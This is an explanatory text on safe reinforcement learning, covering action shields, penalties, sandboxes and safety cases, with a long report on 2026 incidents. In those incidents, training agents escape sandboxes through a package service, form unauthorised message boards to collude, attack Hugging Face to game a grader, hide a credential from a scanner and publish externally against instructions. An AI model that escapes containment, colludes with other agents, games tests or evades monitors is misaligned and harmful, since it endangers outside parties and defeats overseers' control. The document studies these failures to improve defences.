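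| Square | Forward | Over the edge: blocked | Over the edge: replaced, with the safe step's reward | Over the edge: blocked, with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | 0 | −3 | −100 |
| Second | −2 | 0 | −2 | −100 |
| Third | −1 | 0 | −1 | −100 |

The developer now removes the shield, and the learner picks the action with the highest value. In the table's third column, that action is stepping off the cliff, because its value is 0 and the alternative's is −3. The learner walks off the edge at once, although it never had an accident in training and did the task perfectly throughout. In the fourth column the two actions tie, so a learner that breaks ties at random has a one in eight chance of getting through all three squares.

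Recording a penalty fixes this. With α at 0.1, a single recorded penalty lowers the value of stepping over the edge from 0 to −10, which is already worse than walking forward, and more penalties move it towards −100. The learner finds out that the step is bad without having to fall. But the developer has to record the penalty in every square, because the value stays at 0 in any square that the learner never visited in training. Starting all the values at −100 would make the cliff look bad, but it wouldn't help much, because every safe action that the learner hadn't tried would look bad too, and the learner would tend to stick with the first thing that worked.

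### When every action carries some risk

In the corridor an action is either safe or fatal. On an icy road every action has some chance of ending badly, and a shield that demanded certainty would block them all. A *probabilistic shield* works with the risk of each action:

risk of a in s = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable chance of an accident from s′).

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If an action leads 90% of the time to a state with a 1% chance of an accident, and 10% of the time to one with a 30% chance, its risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. The formula assumes that the learner acts as safely as possible from then on, but it may not.

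The developer then sets a threshold, written δ. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the shield allows an action if its risk is at most δ, and if no action passes it allows only the least risky. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available, and allow it if

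δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action.

A lower δ makes the first rule stricter and the second more lenient, which is easy to get wrong when comparing papers. These examples apply both rules to a state with three actions:

| Risks of the three actions | Fixed limit of 5% | Relative rule with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 4% | Allows all three | Allows the first |
| 2%, 3%, 10% | Allows the first two | Allows the first two |
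| 20%, 30%, 60% | Falls back to the first | Allows the first two |

The relative rule leaves the learner some choice even when every action is risky, but it can be too strict when one action has no risk, because it then blocks every action that has any. Jansen and colleagues argue that accepting small risks early can let the learner explore efficiently and may reduce its risk in the long run. In their tests on Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, shielded learners had fewer accidents, performed better and needed far fewer attempts to learn.

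Pranger and Könighofer tested a shield with a fixed limit in a task set on a slippery path beside lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of sliding sideways. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early on and seldom fell in. Without a shield, it eventually did the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Penalties for blocked moves

The corridor is a very small problem, and the learner has a separate value for every action in every square. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested whether penalties still work when a neural network has to estimate the values. Their agent played a version of Snake in which two snakes compete for apples and lose if they collide. While the agent's snake moved along a corridor, a program calculated the risk of each turn at the next crossing. In their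 timing test, calculating the risk up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second.

The researchers rewarded one agent for cutting off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it. They trained this agent in four ways, then had each finished policy play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. The strict shield blocked turns with a collision risk above 1%, and the lenient one blocked turns with a risk above 50%. Each penalty was 100 points, the same as for losing a game.

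| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents did better than the unshielded one during training, but the order reversed once the shield was removed, as one would expect from the corridor example. Penalties from the strict shield recovered only about 45% of the lost wins. Könighofer and colleagues think this may be because the penalty comes long before any crash would. The agent receives a penalty for a turn that could lead to a crash several moves later, and it rarely sees the crash. The strict shield also gives the same penalty for a turn with a 2% risk of a crash as for one that is sure to end in a crash, so the penalties contain less information than the crashes would have.

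Penalties can also reduce performance. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only a learner without penalties found the best path. That learner ranked three actions at each step, and the shield selected the highest-ranked safe one.

### Removing the shield gradually

Carr and colleagues used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, such as reaching an exit while a faster robot chases it. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, or attempts at the task, with at most one safety violation in each. In two of the conditions the shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. These are the average numbers of violations across the six tasks:

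| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

When the shield is removed gradually, the agent occasionally gets to take a forbidden action and receives the real penalty, while the shield still blocks most of its other errors. This gives the agent a little of the experience that the blocked learner in the corridor lacked, and here there were 27 accidents instead of thousands. That number would be acceptable for scratched bumpers but far too high for gas releases.

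Even removing the shield suddenly worked better than never using one, the opposite of the result in Snake. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The unshielded Snake agent learned the game well, whereas Carr and colleagues' unshielded agents often failed to learn their tasks because they hardly ever reached the goal. In one task, the unshielded agent settled in a corner where the patrolling robots couldn't reach it, and its average reward was −100, compared with a best possible reward of +991. The agents in the grid tasks also kept learning after the shield was removed, while the Snake policies were already final. A shield seems most useful as a temporary aid when the agent would otherwise learn little and has time to adjust after the shield is removed.

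### Learning the shield from accidents

The methods described so far require a developer to know the dangers beforehand. Shperberg and colleagues drop that requirement but accept that each kind of accident will happen once. Their agent starts with an empty table. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, a program adds that state and action to the table, and the shield blocks the pair from then on.

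They tested this on a grid where the agent had to walk to a goal. In most episodes the way was clear, but sometimes lava covered one or more tiles. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. It couldn't see the lava and received only a code for the current arrangement, so it couldn't apply what it learned from one arrangement to another. Across five runs, the agent with the table never repeated a mistake and was the only one that reliably found the best route. One of the specialised safety methods made even fewer mistakes because it quickly learned to hardly move, but its average reward was negative. The ordinary learner without a shield also mostly learned to stand still. Shperberg and colleagues suspect this was because it had repeated the same heavily penalised mistakes so often.

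Ten agents that shared one table found the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and they made fewer mistakes as a group. Cars in a fleet could share records of their accidents in the same way, so that after one car crashes, the others can avoid the same error.

Shperberg and colleagues admit that the method relies on three strong assumptions. The states have to be discrete, because a car is never in exactly the same position twice. The table has to fit in memory. And somebody has to identify the action that caused the accident, which is often not the last one. If a car loses its brakes at the top of a hill, the mistake was setting off, and blocking whatever the driver did at the bottom won't prevent another accident. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backwards to find the point of no return, or asking experts to investigate, as happens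 after air accidents. A trained classifier could replace the table and recognise similar dangers that haven't happened yet, but it might also allow a mistake that the table would have blocked.

### A person as the shield

People can often recognise danger without being able to write it down as a rule, so a person can watch the learner and block dangerous actions. William Saunders and three colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017). For about four hours, a person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked its catastrophic moves. A program trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over. The scheme prevented every catastrophe that was simple to recognise. It made more complicated ones rarer, but the agent found situations in which the program failed to block them.

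They concluded that the scheme would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments. To use made-up numbers, a person checking one action per second would need about 280 hours to check a million actions. The program also needs examples of catastrophes to learn from, and if the learner attempts one in every 10,000 actions, collecting 1,000 examples would take about 2,800 hours. Rarer dangers require more hours of checking, although they may be the ones that most need a guard.

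*Parenting* (2019), by Christopher Frye and Ilya Feige, models supervision loosely on how people bring up children. A person guides the agent through unfamiliar situations, and the agent learns from the person's choices and preferences instead of from its own dangerous mistakes. The method solved several small grid problems other researchers had designed to expose unsafe behaviour, and the agent could outperform its "parent" as it matured. The method assumes the parent understands the dangers. This assumption is reasonable for a kitchen robot, but less so for a system that works faster than anyone can follow or in a field where nobody knows what is dangerous.

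### When caution prevents learning

A shield could also improve as the learner gathers data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the developer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. During training, a program counts how often each state follows each action, estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield, normally every 1,000 episodes.

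With little data, the estimate of an action's risk is a wide range. Suppose the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the top of the range, 30%, and blocks the action. The learner then never takes it, so the program gets no more data on it, the range never narrows, and the shield keeps blocking the action even if its true risk is 10%. An *optimistic* shield uses the bottom of the range, 10%, and allows the action, which yields data but will sometimes cause accidents.

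The robust shield wasn't reliably safer. In a simulation of an aircraft avoiding another plane, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often. The estimates for that route became precise while those for other routes stayed imprecise, so the shield rated the familiar route as relatively safe. It then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed.

Their remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. In a 100-step episode, the agent takes five unshielded actions on average. Most may be harmless, but a developer who needed the shield because a single accident was unacceptable couldn't use this remedy. Brorholt and colleagues say that safety during training competes directly with finding a good and safe final policy.

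How far the shield looks ahead matters as well. These shields don't keep track of risks already taken. One that looked a single step ahead and tolerated a 1% risk would let a system run that risk 100 times in a row, with a 63% chance of at least one accident. One of the simulations has the agent collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The final policies, averaged over 100 training runs, came out like this:

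| Steps the shield looks ahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

By the last row, the agent is fairly safe but achieves almost nothing. In another simulation, the agent chose once between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. With shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead, it took the dangerous road, where 40.1% of episodes ended badly. It took the safe road when the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead.

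### Agents that act through language and software

Every shield described here needs a model of danger, which a developer can write, a person can supply by watching the learner, or the learner can acquire through accidents. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach but consider it unavoidable, since there is no other way to know which actions to block in which states. Pranger and Könighofer's tool makes shields much easier to attach to ordinary training programs, but they still list the modelling work as the remaining obstacle, along with the tool's limit to small numbers of states.

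The simulations that Brorholt and colleagues used have between 202 and 2,000 states. An agent that writes messages has far more possible actions than that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens, and no program can calculate a risk for each one. The tank's designers could leave out everything except the water level and the valve, but it's hard to say what a developer could safely leave out of a description of an email, because the same sentence may be harmless when sent to a colleague and a serious leak when sent to a journalist.

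A shield also needs a way to translate what the agent sees into the states of the model. In a grid world, this only requires reading off the coordinates. For an agent with access to a company's computers, it would require determining whether a file is the only copy, or whether a payment request is genuine. *Formal Raising* had the same problem, because its ranked values are no use if the system fails to recognise an attacker. A language model could do the translating, but the shield would then depend on how well that language model recognises danger. A developer who had filtered its training text too thoroughly might have weakened that ability.

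A developer can still block actions with simple properties that a program can check. For example, the program might stop an agent from writing outside one folder, spending more than a set amount or contacting addresses outside the company. These rules are useful, but they apply to one action at a time, whereas the tank's shield accounts for what could happen in the next three seconds. An agent that may not delete a database might be allowed to write and run scripts, and could delete the database by doing both. To block the first step, a shield would need to predict what the script will do on computers that other people are changing at the same time. Nobody has a model for this comparable to the one for the tank. If the agent earns more reward by getting past a rule, training will also strengthen whatever sequence of permitted steps gets it past, much as it strengthens cheating on a test.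 Developers therefore tend to restrict which actions the agent can take and also isolate the whole environment to limit what those actions can affect.

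## Training inside sandboxes and simulations

Unlike a shield, which blocks particular actions, a sandbox allows almost any action but is meant to contain the effects. Inside it, an agent can delete every file, crash the machine or post a password to a fake website, and the developer discards the environment afterwards. If the isolation works, the agent gets feedback on actions that a shield would have blocked, and its mistakes hurt nobody outside.

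### One episode, from task to reward

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to repair software. In each episode, a program starts a fresh virtual computer, copies faulty code onto it and gives the model a description of the fault. The model writes a command, the virtual computer runs it, and the model reads the output before writing its next command. This may go on for hundreds of rounds. When the model signals that it has finished, or runs out of time, a grader runs a set of tests and gives a reward. The developer then deletes the virtual computer, and training makes the commands from rewarded attempts more likely.

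A sandbox can keep a model's bad actions from affecting the outside world, but it doesn't stop training from reinforcing them. If an attempt earned its reward by tampering with the tests, deleting the sandboxed computer removes the altered files, but the tendency to tamper stays in the model's weights and carries over to the next episode.

Developers usually build isolation in layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. Suppose each of three layers fails to stop one escape attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail about once in a million attempts. But if the layers share a component whose failure would bypass all three, and it fails in one attempt in 1,000,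 the overall risk is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the shared component.

Shared components exist because few useful tasks are self-contained. A programmer installs packages of software that other people publish, and a researcher searches the web. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explains that its sandboxed agents fetched packages from an internal service so they wouldn't have to contact public sites directly. Some could also reach web content through a controlled cache. The package service needed internet access to download packages. Removing such a service would rule out many realistic tasks, but a developer who keeps it has to defend it as carefully as the sandbox.

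### Whether the lessons hold outside

Roboticists met the problem of artificial surroundings early because they trained robots in simulation, where practice is faster and doesn't break hardware. A robot might have to slide a box so that it stops after exactly one metre. In a simulator where the friction coefficient is always 0.5, the right launch speed is about 3.1 metres a second, and the robot can memorise it. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.4, the same launch speed sends the box 1.25 metres.

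*Domain randomisation* changes the simulator from one episode to the next. If friction varies, no single speed works every time, and a robot gets more reward by pushing the box a little, watching how far it slides and adjusting the next push. Josh Tobin and colleagues applied the idea to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), training a network on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The network could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The method depends on choosing a range of variation that includes something close to reality, so a robot that has practised with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 0.6 may still fail on ice.

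A developer can do something similar for language agents by varying page layouts, error messages and the speed of tools, but it is harder to say what range of variation would cover the live web. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in what it calls an offline world, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as a collection of saved web pages where agents can practise browsing and using applications without touching real sites. An agent can learn a good deal there about finding information, but it may learn less about the consequences of its actions, because a saved shop page doesn't run out of stock and a mistaken order is never delivered.

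A language model may also notice that its surroundings are artificial. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test then earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. Similarly, two driving systems trained on dry roads can score alike but drive differently in the rain. OpenAI calls it *metagaming* when a model explicitly reasons about how a test or training task works in order to score higher. Varying the surroundings may not stop a model from recognizing a test, because a task with one checkable answer looks like a test regardless of the page layout.

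Models can also behave much worse in a bare sandbox than in a finished product. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the product, but it also suggests that tests in one setting poorly predict behaviour in the other.

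### What happened in training before July

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI's explanation starts with training runs two months earlier.

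On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. Its sandbox blocked the internet, so OpenAI had unintentionally set a task that the agent couldn't finish by any permitted route. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to reach the files through the package service, but failed. On 12 May, another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note in the package service asking whether anyone had it. Agents in other sandboxes found notes like this one and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet.

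The sandbox broke the spreadsheet task by blocking internet access, which the task's writer presumably expected the agent to have. Each measure makes sense alone, but together they meant that the agent could not earn any reward in that episode by working honestly.

OpenAI later searched its training records and found similar behaviour that had earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden original and comparing the outputs. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied the code and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a local imitation of a social media site and make the post show a particular time, which the interface had no way to set. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more control over the machine than intended, and used that control to change the timestamp.

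The second case is hard to grade because the agent produced the result that the instruction named. OpenAI admits that developers often want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. On a broken task, though, only a shortcut can succeed, so any reward goes to behaviour outside the intended limits. This is an extreme version of the hard programming task on which only the cheating attempt scores.

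This kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as passing data between separate tasks, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents first picked up the habit of messaging each other from exercises in which it had given them an approved tool for working together.

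These trends are what one would expect if the rewards were teaching the agents to probe. However, they come from the company's own review, and its monitors had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI would have to repeat the run without the broken tasks to measure how much they contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims only that reinforcement "may have contributed".

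OpenAI also had chances to intervene. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how much this mattered. They rebuilt the package service, which happened to erase the messages, and cybersecurity testing resumed two days later. The agents that built a new message board on 8 July had trained during the weeks the old one existed, so the leak was part of their training exposure, and repairing the service didn't remove what they had learned from it.

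### The tasks that no model had solved

The July test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a stated weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that some tasks were impossible because the stated weakness couldn't actually be exploited in the way the task required. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

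(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

That number probably combines several effects. Unsolved tasks are also the hardest, and agents work on them longest. OpenAI found that agents with larger allowances for reasoning were more likely to use the message board, so part of the difference may come from how long the agents worked rather than from the tasks being impossible.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents shared out work, and some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. When hundreds of agents can share what they find, one agent's discovery gives all of them a way out, so a developer can't treat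 their attempts as independent.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check how they got each flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so this work could not have improved their scores.

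The two investigations differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, and cared less about stealing answers. Both accounts attribute the attack to the pursuit of a higher score. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had roughly 1,300 long transcripts. They analysed these largely with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their account of the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any precise count.

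The transcripts show that not all of the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company, possibly beyond the intended scope, and carried on because of its goal. Others called the activity unethical and left. As with the reflections added to pretraining, recognising the problem did not always determine what a model did next.

### The training run of 20 September

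For two weeks after the July incident, OpenAI paused training that could lead to new products. In August it announced stronger isolation and monitoring. The first escape it disclosed after those changes happened on 20 September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

The agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, using only saved web pages. Rediff, an Indian news site that quotes OpenAI's account at length, reports that the search tool returned unrelated results. The agent guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of web searching, and looked for the answer in a saved copy of that test. When this failed too, it began testing its network access, found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot 18 further questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task. In the other four, it asked for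 ways to get wider web access.

An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned further training of that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour".

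That last detail separates September from the training runs in May and June, when the agents' shortcuts had often been rewarded. But a penalty comes only after the act, as with the robot's broken glasses. If training has reduced escape attempts to one in 100,000 episodes, a run of a million episodes will still contain about ten. If further penalties cut that rate to a tenth, the run should still contain about one. The isolation therefore has to hold on every attempt, including those that will be penalized.

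A single incident can't show whether the penalty was working. Training may have already made such attempts very rare, or the penalty may have been too weak to matter. Telling these apart requires the rate of such attempts over the whole run, which OpenAI reported for the earlier training.

### Closing the exits

OpenAI's most direct response was to remove live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. It also did *red-teaming*, in which teams of agents powered by its strongest cybersecurity models tried to break out. In an October statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

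This claim is narrower than it may appear, because OpenAI also says, in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that the agents found weaknesses that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI fixed what it found and restarted training on 1 October, after what it counts as an 11-day pause.

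Tighter isolation affects what a model learns as well as what it can damage, because an agent can't earn a reward by using an exit that doesn't exist. But it can also make ordinary tasks impossible, for example when a page is missing or a download is blocked. In both May and September, agents started looking for a way out after a permitted tool failed to give them what they needed. So a developer who removes internet access also has to check that every task can still be done.

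Isolation is also expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, cites the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler on *air-gapping*, or physically separating a data centre from the internet. Adler said that research teams would have to work on site at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI had already described its August changes as causing great cost and delay, although they fell well short of an air gap.

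### Rewarding a model for stopping

OpenAI also plans to repair broken tasks and to use graders that look at how an agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. These graders would reward an agent for pointing out that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The size of that reward needs some care. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability b that its task is broken. If it stops, it earns s when the task really is broken and nothing otherwise. If it keeps working honestly, it has a chance p of solving a task that isn't broken, for a reward of 1. Stopping pays better when

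b × s > (1 − b) × p.

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the agent does better by stopping once it estimates at least a 29% chance that the task is broken. Raising s to 1 lowers the threshold to about 17%, so the agent would give up on many difficult tasks that it could have solved. Lowering s to 0.1 raises the threshold to 67%. Developers want models to persist with hard problems, and a large reward for stopping discourages that.

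Cheating can be worth more than either stopping or honest work. If b and s are both 0.5, stopping is worth 0.25 on average and honest work is worth 0.1, but a shortcut might earn an average of 0.4 after penalties. If better graders catch the shortcut often enough to bring its average down to −0.2, stopping becomes the best choice. A reward for stopping can therefore supplement cheating detection but not replace it.

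The grader also has to know which tasks are broken, and nobody knew this for all 198 unsolved tasks in ExploitGym. A developer could instead take tasks that models can solve and remove a necessary file or permission. The developer would then know the right response, and the agent would practise recognising impossible tasks. Repairing every broken task might be a mistake, because an agent trained only on working tasks would have no experience of stopping, and users will give it some tasks that don't work.

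### Moving out of the sandbox in stages

No simulation includes every situation a model will encounter, so developers can gradually expand its use outside the simulation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. Employees found failures that earlier tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions said to post the results only on OpenAI's internal chat system, but the contest's instructions said to publish them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox before publishing the result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants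 had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leaked training technique was useful, but closing the submission would have been too late to contain a dangerous one as well.

In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so checking one action at a time would have missed the disguise. OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it.

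OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion. The replays are modest evidence, partly because a model doesn't always behave the same way in the same situation.

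OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. It hadn't been running its monitors for internal use on the tests involved, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A sandbox needs at least as much monitoring as an employee's computer, even though a staged approach usually assumes that this first stage is the safest. A model at this stage may not have finished its safety training, and its developers may have turned safeguards off to see what it can do.

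By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring in the first stage and more on the model's own conduct later. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its main public model, so the internal stage worked as intended in that case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission.

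### Safety cases for training

A *safety case* is a developer's written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments and note that safety-critical industries have used them. For a training run, a simple case might claim that an agent can't harm outsiders because the network is closed, and that staff will detect and stop any agent that gets through. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out.

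On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

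The guidelines combine several measures already described. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists among them cleaning up training tasks, penalising attempts to exploit the environment, using versions of the model still in training to attack the sandbox, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels at which they would stop. Automatic graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning. If training punished suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

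The September escape is a useful test of the idea, because OpenAI already had a safety case for that run. It relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. An alert did go off, as the second predicted, but detection helped less than it should have because the run continued for hours. Writing down the assumptions didn't prevent the escape, but it made clear which part of the argument had failed, and therefore that the safety of other runs relying on the same network restrictions was also in doubt.

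Thezvi wasn't sure the proposed guidelines would be enough, but thought full adoption would be a great improvement. Their effectiveness depends heavily on who checks the evidence. OpenAI has since made large-scale red-teaming part of its safety cases, though its own agents do the red-teaming. In October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research disclosed several further weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.
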